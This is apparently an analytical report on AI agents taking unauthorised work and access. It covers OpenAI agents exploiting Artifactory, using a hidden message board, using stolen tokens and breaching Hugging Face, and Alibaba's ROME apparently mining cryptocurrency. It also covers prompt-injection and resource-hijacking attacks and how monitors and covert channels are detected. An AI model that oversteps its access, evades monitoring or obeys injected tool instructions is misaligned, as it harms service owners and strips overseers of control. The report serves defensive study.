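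Artifactory shows how a service's position in a network can let an agent reach places it can't reach directly. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents first used Artifactory on June 4 to send requests to outside addresses they chose. On June 12, an agent had it send a request to itself through an internal address that a machine uses only to contact its own programs. No sandbox could have sent that request directly. The reply contained only Artifactory's version number, but it came from a part of the system that trusted requests made on the same machine.

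Engineers call this *server-side request forgery*. OpenAI treats it as a flaw in Artifactory, so these cases were break-ins. Tymshare's compiler had no such flaw, so a confused deputy can also arise without a bug, from permissions that are each reasonable on their own.

Capabilities are harder to apply to fetching than to files. Reading a public web page requires no permission, so the caller has none to pass to the service. An owner could limit the service to fetching what the caller could have reached directly, but that would make a package mirror pointless, since it exists to fetch what the sandboxes can't. The owner can still limit the mirror to the public package collections, which leaves an agent that takes control of its requests with much less to gain.

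### Free computing from a browser

Around 2012, several companies offered phone browsers that did most of their work on the companies' servers. A server loaded each page, ran its scripts, and sent the phone the finished result. This helped people with slow phones, but it also let anyone who could write a web page run programs on the servers for free.

In *Abusing Cloud-Based Browsers for Fun and Profit* (2012), Tendulkar and colleagues measured the computing and memory limits of four cloud-based browsers, then built a data-processing system on one of them, Puffin. The system used MapReduce, a standard method that splits a job among many workers and then combines their results. To count the words in a thousand documents, for instance, some workers each count the words in a few documents, and others add up the counts. In this system, the workers were browser sessions on Puffin's servers.

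The team ran three common jobs: counting words, searching text for a pattern, and sorting. They used at most 100 megabytes of data to avoid burdening a service whose owner hadn't agreed to this use. They concluded that such browsers could provide free computing on a large scale.

That conclusion is an extrapolation, because the team chose not to run the larger jobs for which free servers would be worth having. An ordinary laptop can quickly count, search or sort 100 megabytes of text, so any saving at this size was small.

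Even so, the method can meet the break-even condition that the checksum experiment did not meet, because one short script can start a very long calculation. The work saved can grow until the service stops the script.

The advantage is smaller for the jobs the team actually ran. Counting words takes little arithmetic per word, but every word must first reach the server. If the text has to pass through the caller's machine, sending it may take as much work as counting it, which is the problem Kohring had with his 500 numbers. The caller gains more if the server can collect the data directly from where it is stored.

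The 2012 experiment counts as hidden work because the companies offered to display web pages, not to sort other people's data. It is less certain that the interaction was permitted. Running a page's script doesn't require exploiting a software flaw, but the team also worked out how Puffin's phone app communicated with its servers and wrote their own program to replace the app. A company that lets anyone use its browser hasn't necessarily agreed to that.

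### The screenshot service

OpenAI's agents used a similar service in July 2026, but mainly for its internet connection. The service loads a web page and returns a screenshot of it. According to OpenAI, agents had it load pages containing scripts. The service's browser ran each script, which requested information from other websites and wrote the replies into the page. The agent then extracted the information from the screenshot.

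A screenshot can hold a lot of data, although it is an awkward way to receive it. At 6 bits per character, as in the files on the message board, a legible screenshot with 1,000 characters carries 6,000 bits. A checker that replies only "pass" or "fail" would have to answer at least 6,000 times to convey as much.

Most of this was ordinary use of a public service, but the parts that came before and after were not:

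| Part of the process | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| Getting a request from the sandbox to the internet | A flaw in Artifactory |
| Having the service load a page and run its script | Ordinary use |
| Collecting public information from other websites | Ordinary use |
| Returning the result as a picture | Ordinary use |
| Collecting data from Hugging Face's production systems, in one instance | A credential that agents had obtained by exploiting a flaw |

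In that last case, the picture contained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage. The agent tested them and reported on the message board that they worked.

The process as a whole was a break-in, but the screenshot service's part in it was hidden work, assuming its rules allowed such pages. The service's owner could have checked the software for bugs and found nothing wrong. If OpenAI had closed the flaw in Artifactory, agents that depended on that flaw could no longer have reached the screenshot service, even though the service itself had not changed.

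OpenAI doesn't say why agents needed a screenshot service when they could already send requests through Artifactory. A likely reason is that a package service can fetch a file but can't run a script, whereas a browser can run one that makes several requests and combines the replies.

The screenshot service fits Hardy's description only loosely. His compiler had a permission that Tymshare had deliberately withheld from customers. The screenshot service had ordinary internet access, which its owner was happy for anyone to use. OpenAI had withheld internet access from the agents, and the service's owner couldn't have known that. Artifactory is a closer match, because OpenAI had given it a connection for one purpose and agents used that connection for another.

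An earlier episode shows why a login matters. On May 26, agents on a separate research job found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had left exposed on the web. The agents already had some web access through a controlled cache, but they used one token to set up a small program on a Hugging Face feature that hosts users' applications. The program passed their requests on to other sites. It was working within four minutes, and a minute later an agent used it to search Google for a file it wanted.

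Hugging Face offers this feature for people to run their own programs, so using it doesn't require exploiting a software flaw. But the tokens belonged to strangers, and OpenAI's agents had no right to use them. Under this report's definitions, running programs with those tokens was a break-in, while having a public screenshot service display a page is not.

### The agent that apparently mined cryptocurrency

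In each of these cases, an agent or a person got work out of somebody else's service. Alibaba's agent ROME is a boundary case because it reportedly diverted computing capacity that was already there for its training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the incident in a section on safety data.

ROME learned partly by reinforcement learning, attempting tasks in which it could call tools and run code. During this training, firewall alerts flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. In mining, computers perform huge numbers of calculations for a chance to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder.

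The team changed their minds after comparing the times of the alerts with training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the logs for those episodes, they saw the agent start the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. This happened intermittently in several training runs, although none of the tasks asked for or required mining.

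The team concluded that the agent had used graphics processors for mining, which took capacity away from training and raised costs. In one instance, it had also opened a *reverse tunnel*, a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address that can let someone there control the machine. The report attributes both to reinforcement learning and calls them "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools.

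The three questions are difficult to apply to this case. If the processors belonged to the agent's own sandbox, running a mining program on them may have broken no access rule, and the mining would be hidden work, like an employee using a company van for a private removals business. But the report says that the mining diverted capacity from training and that the unsafe behaviour went beyond the intended sandbox. If the agent had to leave its sandbox to reach the processors, doing so was a break-in. In either case, the network traffic broke the firewall's rules.

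Some readers of the report suspected instead that the agent had installed a package containing someone else's malware. They pointed to the tunnel, because an agent that can already run code inside Alibaba Cloud has little use for a way in from outside, while an intruder looking for machines to mine on would find one very useful.

This explanation is plausible because such attacks are common. The security company Trend Micro has described several criminal groups that plant mining software on Alibaba Cloud machines and disable the built-in security program. Chang (2026) reports in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* that China's cybersecurity agency, CNCERT, has warned that malicious "skills", add-ons that extend what an AI system can do, can trick users into running mining software. Neither source is about ROME, so they show only that such an attack would not be unusual.

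The team's evidence against this explanation is weaker than it first appears. If an agent installs a malicious package, the suspicious traffic will still coincide with a tool call, and the log will still show that the agent made the call. Several runs could also have installed the same package, so repetition doesn't rule this out. The strongest evidence is the team's statement that the agent "proactively" started the relevant steps, because the team had seen the logs and its critics had not. But the statement could describe an agent that typed a command to start mining, or one that installed a package without knowing what was in it.

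The report describes the incident in only two paragraphs and quotes none of the commands. It omits how much computing time the mining used, where the mining program came from, and whose account would have received the coins. Knowing the last two would probably settle the dispute. The team knew that agents can pick up malicious code, because the safety exercises they built afterwards included malicious files and vulnerable packages, but they don't say whether they ruled this out as the cause of the incident.

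The motive is also unclear. OpenAI's agents broke rules in ways that might have helped them pass their tasks, so training could reward what they did, but mined coins wouldn't have raised ROME's score. The team calls the mining "instrumental" but doesn't explain what it was supposed to help the agent achieve. A model can pick up a useless habit in training, but an outside criminal would have had an obvious reason to mine.

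Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported in March 2026 that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions. The headline goes further than the published account, which supports the claim that the agent's tool calls set off the mining but doesn't establish that mining was the model's idea. Even if it was, ROME would be an example of an agent misusing its owner's machines, not getting free computing from someone else's service.

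### Has an agent used a checker as a processor?

The closest modern equivalent of the 2001 experiment would be an agent that submits work to a checker to get a calculation done. For example, it might send a program to a fast test server just to have the program run there. The agent could use the result of the calculation from the reply, whether or not the submission passed.

One training task in OpenAI's technical report came close to this without being an example of it. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. It could send inputs to a checker, which ran the hidden library and let the agent compare the outputs with those of its own version. The hidden library therefore did calculations for the agent, but this was the checker's purpose, so it was ordinary use. The agent then found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, and used it to get at the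 library and copy it into its answer. In that break-in, the agent took the answer rather than processor time.

Other agents tried to put their own code into the container that evaluated their work. The evaluator's machine would then have run that code for them, but their aim was to hide how they had obtained the answer.

OpenAI does not mention any agent submitting valid programs just to use a faster processor, but this is only weak evidence that it never happened. When the company reviewed its agents' recorded reasoning, it reported how often they cheated, probed the systems around them, and communicated without permission. Submitting valid programs to get a faster processor might not have counted as any of these.

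A simpler reason to expect few such cases in this setting is that OpenAI's agents could already run code in sandboxes, and some had very large reasoning budgets. They mostly lacked other things, such as a file, an internet connection, or a solvable task. The agent of May 12, for example, needed a protein database, which more processing power wouldn't have provided.

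## Can a tool or an outsider take an agent's own work?

A tool that an agent calls, or a stranger who can send it a message, may be able to use the agent as a service. The agent has a model that can write and reason, and often a budget, accounts and processors, and somebody pays for all of them.

The three questions for recognizing hidden work still apply if we treat whoever pays for the agent as the owner. Suppose a company's coding agent answers a stranger's homework question. This can happen without a software flaw, and the company may have no rule against it, but the company didn't set up the agent to help strangers with homework.

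When an agent does extra work on somebody's bill, it is theft if someone else receives a result they could use, and waste if nobody does. The usual terms don't separate the two clearly. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists the "hijacking" of processors among 13 things a malicious tool can do, but defines it by the victim's slowdown, which is waste.

### A tool that asks the model for help

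In MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, the programs that offer tools are called servers. Normally the application that runs the model, such as a code editor, makes the requests and the servers only answer them. A feature called *sampling* lets a server send a prompt to the application, which runs it through the user's model and returns the text to the server.

Sampling has good uses. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of a tool that summarizes files. With sampling, the user's model can write the summary, so the toolmaker doesn't have to run or pay for a model.

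Unit 42 then built a code-summarizing tool that abused the feature. When a user asked for a summary, the tool sent the model a single request for both the summary and a fictional story. The model wrote both, and the user paid for about 1,000 words they hadn't wanted. The coding assistant in the test condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the user saw an ordinary summary. The story went to the server and appeared in its log.

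The demonstration shows that a server can steal text that someone else paid for. The story it took was worthless, and a thousand words usually costs a few cents at most, but the server could have requested something useful in the same way. Unit 42 tested only one assistant, which it doesn't name, and notes that others might show the full reply or warn the user.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project recommended, but didn't require, that there "always be a human in the loop" who can deny sampling requests. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that none of the three applications it covers (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) visibly distinguished a server's prompt from the user's own. Users can't easily refuse a server's request if they can't tell that it came from the server.

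Unit 42 recommends limiting how often a server may make requests and how much text each kind of task may use. The second limit would have worked well here, because 1,000 extra words is far more than a short summary needs. It would be less effective against a server that requested a short but valuable answer.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have since decided to phase out sampling. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) argued mainly that few applications supported sampling and that it was hard to implement correctly, but also called it the "most security-sensitive of the three" features. The decision took effect with the July 28, 2026 version of MCP, and sampling will stay in the protocol for at least twelve months after that. The project's developer guide, *Sampling*, now advises toolmakers to call an AI provider directly with their own key, so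 that they pay for the text they request.

Two other changes restrict sampling in the meantime. The Model Context Protocol project requires servers to tie each sampling request to something the application asked for. In the new version, a server also can't send a sampling request separately (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It must answer the tool call with a list of what else it needs, and the application supplies this when it repeats the call. Neither change would have stopped Unit 42's tool, which asked for the story while handling a summary the user had requested.

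### Exam answers at someone else's expense

Removing sampling won't solve the whole problem, because a tool can also get work out of an agent through its ordinary replies, which the model reads. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool whose replies led agents to answer unrelated exam questions and return the answers to the toolmaker.

The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, 77 percent of the stolen answers were correct on average, compared with the 87 percent that DeepSeek reports for the model under normal conditions. The detailed results show that the 77 percent average is for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone, although the abstract reads as if it covered all four models in the study. In one set of tests, GPT-4o scored 76 percent instead of its usual 89, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 44 instead of 83.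 Guessing among four options would give 25 percent.

This is a clear demonstration of theft of useful work, because an outsider received mostly correct answers and the user paid for them. The theft was inefficient, since the outsider gained much less than the user lost. The extra work generally used more than 6,000 tokens per user task, about 19 percent of the task's normal usage. Most of those tokens came from the model rereading the agent's earlier work, which it had to do before answering anything. Someone who asked the model directly would have paid for little more than the question and the answer. The outsider can still profit, because sending a short question costs them almost nothing.

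Zhang, Wang and colleagues used only their own agents and tools, and models that are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current models. After each task, they also had another model check the full record for signs of an attack. It caught 61 percent of the hijacked runs on average, ranging from 39 to 96 percent depending on the agent and the model.

### Requests from people with no right to ask

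An outsider may not need a malicious tool if the agent accepts messages from strangers. In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *resource hijacking*, in which an attacker gets an agent to use a valuable resource for the attacker, though the agent never hands it over. For example, an agent might refuse to reveal the key to a paid service but still use that key to run a stranger's job, which would make it a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

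Zeng and colleagues defined "resource" broadly, with six categories: computing equipment, credentials and permissions, quotas and budgets, identities such as official accounts, private information, and channels such as company email. They had a language model write 300 scenarios, 50 per category, with three prompts per scenario, or 900 in all. Each scenario specified the resource, its normal use, the attacker's goal, and what would show that the agent had used the resource.

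To measure actual use, they ran each case in a separate workspace. Local scripts stood in for the GPUs, accounts and other resources, and logged what the agent did. Fixed rules checked the logs first, and a language model judged only the cases the rules couldn't settle. They used logs rather than relying on the agent's answer alone because agents sometimes claim to have done something they haven't.

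They also tested a version of each attack that asked for the resource itself, or for the means to control it. The attacker's goal and the agent's tools stayed the same. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Agent asked to hand the resource over | Agent asked to use it for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% |
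| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% |

All four models ran in OpenClaw, a program for running agents. When Zeng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 72.3 percent of the attacks still worked.

The models seem to have learned to protect keys and passwords, but not what they give access to. Gemini's lower figure doesn't show that it was more careful, because in 83.3 percent of the failed attacks on Gemini it never used the resource, and only 4.8 percent ended in a refusal or another safety response. Gemini therefore turned down fewer than 2 percent of all attacks on safety grounds, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5.5.

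It isn't obvious that the agents should have refused. Each prompt reached the agent as a message from its user, with no trusted record of who sent it. Agents exist to use their owners' resources on request, and an agent that treated every user as a stranger would be useless. The high rates are therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement by the models than of the danger of letting strangers write to an agent that can't tell them from its owner.

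The 900 test cases used simulated resources, so nobody received anything of value, and many of the scenarios concern identities or permissions rather than work. The evidence for theft of useful work comes from two live trials. Zeng and colleagues staged both thefts with agents they had set up, but the agents did real work. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent used its paid access to a model to evaluate samples for the attacker and sent back the results. In a group chat on Lark, a workplace messaging service, an agent used its GPUs to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) for the attacker.

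### A check on who is asking

Zeng and colleagues' defence, ResGate, adds the missing information about who sent the request. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a small language model reads the request and fills in a form. The form records whether the request needs a valuable resource, which of the six categories the resource belongs to, and what the agent would do with it, such as check its status, use it up or transfer it. The model has instructions to ignore any claim of permission in the request.
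2. If the form says that the request needs no valuable resource, ResGate passes the request straight to the agent.
3. Otherwise, ordinary program code looks up the category and the action in a fixed list of permissions. The sender's identity comes from the surrounding system, as it would after a login, so a stranger can't become the owner by claiming to be.
4. If the form is unusable or the list doesn't allow the action, ResGate rejects the request.

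Suppose a stranger asks a company's agent to train a model on the company's GPU. The form records this as a request to use up computing capacity. The list allows strangers only to check the status of that capacity, so ResGate rejects the request. It would accept the same request from the owner.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, ResGate reduced the success rate from 84.1 to 23.6 percent. The agent still completed 89.3 percent of legitimate tasks, compared with 90.4 percent without the defence. With the best of three existing defences, the success rate was 55.1 percent and the agent completed only 65.4 percent of legitimate tasks.

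The remaining 23.6 percent comes from errors by the language model that filled in the forms. ResGate let through about 28 percent of the 750 attacks that had worked without it, by Zeng and colleagues' count. The permissions in this test allowed a stranger to do nothing except check a resource's status, so the fixed rule would have blocked every attack whose form was correct. For the attacks that got through, the model must have recorded that they needed no valuable resource, or only checked on one.

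The results vary a lot by category. With ResGate, 6 percent of attacks on identities succeeded, compared with 58.7 percent of attacks on private information. This may be because a question about a confidential document can look a lot like a harmless status check.

A success rate of 23.6 percent is also high because an attacker who wants a GPU for the weekend can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If each request had an independent 23.6 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 74 percent. The real figure is probably lower, since a model that detects one attack is likely to detect similar ones. An owner could reduce the risk by applying the same rule again when the agent calls the GPU, because the call itself shows which resource is involved.

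ResGate checks only the initial request, so it wouldn't have caught Unit 42's tool. The user was entitled to a summary, and the server sent the request for a story later.

The permissions in the test were also simpler than most companies would need, with one owner who could do anything and strangers who could do almost nothing. A real list would have to cover colleagues who may use some resources but not others, so ResGate would have to categorize resources correctly. Its categories aren't yet consistent. The study's general definitions put GPUs under "material" resources, while the form's instructions put them under "energy". This didn't affect the test because every category had the same permissions.

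### Instructions that arrive as errors

Agents rely on error messages to correct their mistakes. Patel and Pai (2026) suspected in *VATS* that this reliance makes models more willing to follow instructions in an error message.

In one experiment, researchers gave each of four models five tools and controlled the replies from one tool, a code search. The replies contained instructions to email data from the user's workspace to an outside address. Models followed the instructions 16.7 percent of the time when the reply reported a successful search, and 50 percent of the time when it reported an error.

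These percentages come from very few messages. Patel and Pai tried three success messages and one initial error message on each of four models, so the 16.7 percent for success messages is 2 of 12 model-message pairs, and the 50 percent for the error message is 2 of 4. Results also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 followed only the error message, GPT-5.5 followed neither kind, and Qwen3-Coder followed two of the success messages but not the error message.

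Patel and Pai then varied the error message automatically and kept the versions that worked best. After one round, they had at least one that worked on each model. Across all the versions, about 40 per model, GPT-5.5 obeyed 23 percent of the time and GLM-5.1 67 percent. This shows that an attacker who keeps trying can find an error message that works. It doesn't show that errors work better than other replies, because Patel and Pai didn't try to improve the success messages in the same way.

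The same messages failed completely in two real products, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, which ran two of the same models. Both flagged the instruction as an attempt to steal data. Patel and Pai credit the products' safeguards, but also note that both agents had another way to search the code and so didn't need the broken tool. They think an agent without an alternative might have followed the instruction.

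They recommend four precautions:

- Keep technical error codes separate from advice on what to do next.
- Check that an error really came from the system.
- Look for commands hidden in the text of an error.
- Ask the user before following instructions in an error.

The first seems especially useful because it would let an agent learn that a file is missing without treating the rest of the message as an order.

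The study shows that a false error can pull an agent away from its job. When models obeyed the error, they abandoned the user's task 80 percent of the time. The user would then have paid for a run that didn't do what they had asked, although Patel and Pai didn't measure that cost. The study doesn't show theft of computing, since the attacker wanted data rather than work.

### One reply, billed many times

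A tool can also increase the user's bill without giving the agent a new task, by returning long replies. AI providers charge for all the text sent to a model on each call. An application usually resends the earlier conversation, including old tool replies, so that the model can continue its work. The user therefore pays for a long reply again at every later step.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues, whose experiments with deleting and compressing old replies came up earlier, studied how a malicious tool could exploit this. They call it a *denial-of-wallet* attack, a term from cloud computing for making a victim's bill grow until it does damage. If the first prompt has *P* tokens, each tool reply adds *T* tokens, and the application calls the model *N* times, the total input is

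$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T.$$

With a prompt of 500 tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens, 20 calls use 200,000 tokens of input and 40 calls use 800,000, so doubling the number of calls quadruples the input. Input also grows this way in long, legitimate tasks, but a malicious tool makes the problem worse by sending longer replies and giving the agent a reason to keep calling.

In 243 test runs with six families of models, a run's total input reached as much as 14,293 times the input of its first call. This ratio exaggerates the effect, because the runs started from a message of only 2 to 10 tokens, and one ordinary session reached 209 times its first input. The difference in cost is easier to interpret, and a company that runs thousands of sessions would notice it. Among the sessions with a listed price, the 69 attacks cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the nine ordinary sessions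 cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most.

These attacks are waste, because the toolmaker gets no useful result from them. The same is true of the loops that Lee and colleagues provoked and the accidental overruns in Khan's catalogue.

As a defence, Zhang, Xia and colleagues had the application check the size of the input, how fast it was growing, the number of tool calls and the total cost against set limits before each new call to the model. They replayed 41 recorded attacks against three versions of these limits, from strict to relaxed, and all three stopped every attack. The owner still pays for the call that crosses a limit, but not for any after it.

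Fixed limits also interrupted legitimate tasks. With the middle version, the limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 such tasks in one test, each needing 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers applied that limit only if the input was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none, but the spending limit still cut off seven.

They then tried releasing more money only after the application had confirmed that the agent was making progress. Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks this way, compared with 13 of 24 under a fixed limit of $0.10, and the average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. Each task had ten milestones that a program could check exactly. Many real tasks have no such milestones, and an owner who relied on the agent's own account of its progress would let the agent approve its own budget.

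Zhang, Xia and colleagues also searched the code of 3,830 public projects for MCP servers and the software that connects them. Only 71 showed any sign of the four limits, and none had all four. These counts don't show how many users are protected, because the limits belong in the application that calls the model. A server gets only the requests sent to it, so it has no information about how often the application sends an old reply back to the model or what the user has agreed to spend.

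## How can hidden work be detected?

A spending limit cuts off an expensive run whatever the agent is doing. To find out what the agent is doing, an owner needs a record of its behaviour and a reason to look at it. At both Alibaba and OpenAI, ordinary security tools meant to detect break-ins provided that reason.

### What the alarms caught

*Let It Flow* reports that the first sign of ROME's apparent mining came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not the training curves. A burst of alerts arrived early one morning, some about attempts to reach the internal network, and more followed at irregular times. The team linked them to ROME by matching the alert times to the agent's tool calls.

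Such a match is weaker evidence the more often the agent was calling tools anyway. If it was calling tools half the time, ten unrelated alerts would all fall during tool calls about once in 1,000 tries. If it was calling them 95 percent of the time, this would happen about 600 times in 1,000. The team matched the alerts to specific episodes, which makes a coincidence less likely, but didn't publish the figures needed to calculate the odds.

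OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others before its agents breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe any response.

On June 27, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries the same numbered entry point on many machines to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't say why, but a likely reason is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a port sweep could have looked like part of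 their task.

The July 4 outage led to a much bigger response, which treated the problem as a compromised server. Responders found an unauthorized user account and some added programs that could run commands. The June responders had identified the message board, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about it. The rebuilt service therefore closed one way in but still let agents communicate through the cache, and a new board appeared within days.

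OpenAI reports no further alert until 12:03 UTC on July 19, nearly eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A separate intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered this alert by making unusual requests to the systems that manage identities and permissions. Hugging Face had announced its breach on July 16. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the two incidents only on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

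Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

These automatic alerts were for signs of a break-in (a port sweep and strange identity requests) and of overload (an outage), not for the notes themselves. People noticed the message board in May by observing an agent, and in June while investigating something else.

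### Reading the agents' reasoning

In a different kind of monitoring, AI systems read agents' recorded reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI previously used this mainly on internal coding agents and is now extending it to training and evaluation. The company says its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it in hindsight, after improving its reviews' ability to find this kind of behaviour. It also doesn't report how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged, which matters because staff will learn to ignore a monitor that pages them constantly.

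OpenAI may already have had enough warning time. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the breach, and responders had correctly identified its cause. A new rule on what staff should do after being paged therefore seems at least as important as the monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If the rule had applied on June 27, staff would probably have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the alert was real.

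### Finding channels before agents run

An owner can find some hidden channels by examining a service's design. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic way to do this. The analyst draws a table with a row for each property that programs share and a column for each operation they can perform, then marks a cell R if the operation reveals something about the property (*references* it) and M if the operation can *modify* it.

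Here is a small matrix for an invented package cache that serves several sandboxes:

| Shared property | Download a package | Upload a file | Browse the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names are stored | R, M | M | R |
| Contents of stored files | R | M | |
| Free disk space | M | R, M | |

Downloading has an M in the first row because the cache keeps a copy of anything new. It also has an R because the reply shows whether the package was already there. Uploading reveals something about disk space because it fails when the disk is full.

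The analyst then looks for rows where one sandbox can perform an operation marked M and another can perform one marked R. In the second row, one sandbox can upload a file and another can download it, which is how OpenAI's agents exchanged notes in May. In the third row, one sandbox could fill the disk, causing another's upload to fail. That channel would be slow and would disrupt everybody's work.

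Suppose the owner now removes uploading and browsing, since installing packages requires neither. The second row loses its only M and the third loses its only R, so both channels close. The first row still has both marks in the download column, because one sandbox can download a package and another can find out that somebody did. Downloading is the only operation the sandboxes need, and it is enough to make a channel, so the owner must separate the caches or accept a small leak.

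For a pair of marks to count as a channel, Kemmerer also requires a way for the two programs to start communicating and keep their steps in order. Finding such a way takes insight into the system. The analyst can ignore pairs of programs that are already allowed to communicate with each other.

Some connections are indirect. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Anyone who can see the list indirectly learns something from the password file, so the analyst adds an R to show this. The cache would need the same treatment if a clean-up program deleted the least-used packages, because the listing would then reveal something about what other sandboxes had been using. The analyst keeps adding marks until there are none left to add.

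Kemmerer also gives criteria for timing channels, but the lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* limit the method to storage channels. That limit is probably more realistic for a busy shared service. Nearly every operation there both affects and reveals response time, so a row for response time would be marked almost everywhere and wouldn't help the analyst choose what to investigate.

Kemmerer doesn't promise the method will find every channel. An analyst can miss a property. A written description of a system may also omit operations that exist in its code, so Kemmerer recommends repeating the analysis on the code. Even then, an analyst who doesn't know about a software flaw will probably leave out the operation it makes possible.

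### Signals while agents run

The matrix shows what agents could do. To find out what they actually do, an owner has to watch their requests.

The simplest signal is a write to a service that agents are only supposed to read from. OpenAI dates the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to April 20. A rule that flagged every write made with the shared installation credential would have raised an alarm that day, 68 days before the port sweep. Although the right rule is always easier to choose in hindsight, this one follows directly from why OpenAI issued the credential, so choosing it would not have required predicting that agents would leave each other notes.

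Failure rates can also give early warning, because an agent looking for a way around a restriction usually fails a few times first. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed, about 35 hours before the first success. The checksum experiment would also have stood out, because nearly all its messages failed a test that ordinary messages nearly always pass. Failures are harder to interpret when agents are repairing software, since failed tests are a normal part of that work. A request that the service refused because it fell outside the task is stronger evidence than a failed test.

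Exact repeats of a request often come from automatic retries or an agent stuck in a loop. Nearly identical requests in which one part keeps changing may come from an agent searching for a hidden value or transferring a file in pieces, as on OpenAI's message board. A legitimate program processing a long list produces the same pattern, so someone has to check what the changing part contains.

An owner can also compare an agent's use of a service with what its task requires. A repair job that needs 50 packages should produce roughly 50 downloads, plus some retries. Thousands of requests would need an explanation, even if each one looked normal. OpenAI learned of its agents' heavy use of Artifactory only when the service stopped working.

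OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys placed where agents might look for something useful. An agent doing only its assigned work has no reason to request a decoy, so even a single request is worth investigating.

### Statistical tests for timing channels

A timing channel can change the pattern of traffic, even though it leaves no file for an owner to find. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, built one between Purdue and Georgetown universities that carried about 17 bits per second. In each short interval, the sender either sent a packet for 1 or stayed silent for 0, so the gaps between packets were close to multiples of one interval. Gaps in ordinary traffic vary more freely.

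They devised two tests for this regularity. One checked whether the spread of the gaps stayed constant over time, and the other measured how many gaps were nearly equal. Both caught every example of the simple channel but were less reliable when the researchers disguised it. Out of ten ordinary samples for each type of traffic, the first test flagged none, and the second flagged one with most settings.

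Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, ran a larger comparison of four tests, including the first of the 2004 tests. They set each to flag 1 percent of ordinary samples and tried it on 100 samples from each of three channels. One was the simple channel and another was a later design by Cabuk. The third, JitterBug, is a keyboard device that leaks what someone types by slightly delaying keystrokes. The tests caught these shares:

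| Test | Simple channel | Cabuk's later channel | JitterBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference from the normal mix of gaps | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Constant spread (the 2004 test) | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy of the gaps | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| How well earlier gaps predict the next one | 100% | 100% | 4% |

No single test caught all three channels, but the last two tests together did. An owner who ran both would get false alarms on up to 2 percent of ordinary samples. The 2004 test did much worse than in its original trial, which Gianvecchio and Wang attribute mainly to how much ordinary traffic varies. The original trial's ten samples could easily have missed that variation.

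The perfect scores apply to three known channels on networks whose normal traffic the researchers had already recorded. Agents would probably be harder to test this way, because each sample contained 2,000 packets and an agent may make far fewer tool calls in a session. Waiting for 2,000 packets also delays the alarm. In the simple channel, about half the intervals are silent, so 2,000 packets carry roughly 4,000 bits. An alarm at that point could help the owner shut the channel down, but it would come too late to protect a 64-bit key.

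### A monitor for outgoing messages

An agent that can send messages can hide data in their wording or formatting. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that checks outgoing text in ten stages. Some stages rewrite the message to remove places where data could be hidden. Others estimate how much hidden data it might contain or control when it is sent.

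Metere tested the monitor on nine methods of hiding data in text, with 20 trials of each, and the monitor flagged every trial. By default, it still let the hidden data through intact for four of the methods, because stages that might damage ordinary messages only keep a log at first. With every stage switched on, the receiver recovered no hidden data from any of the nine methods.

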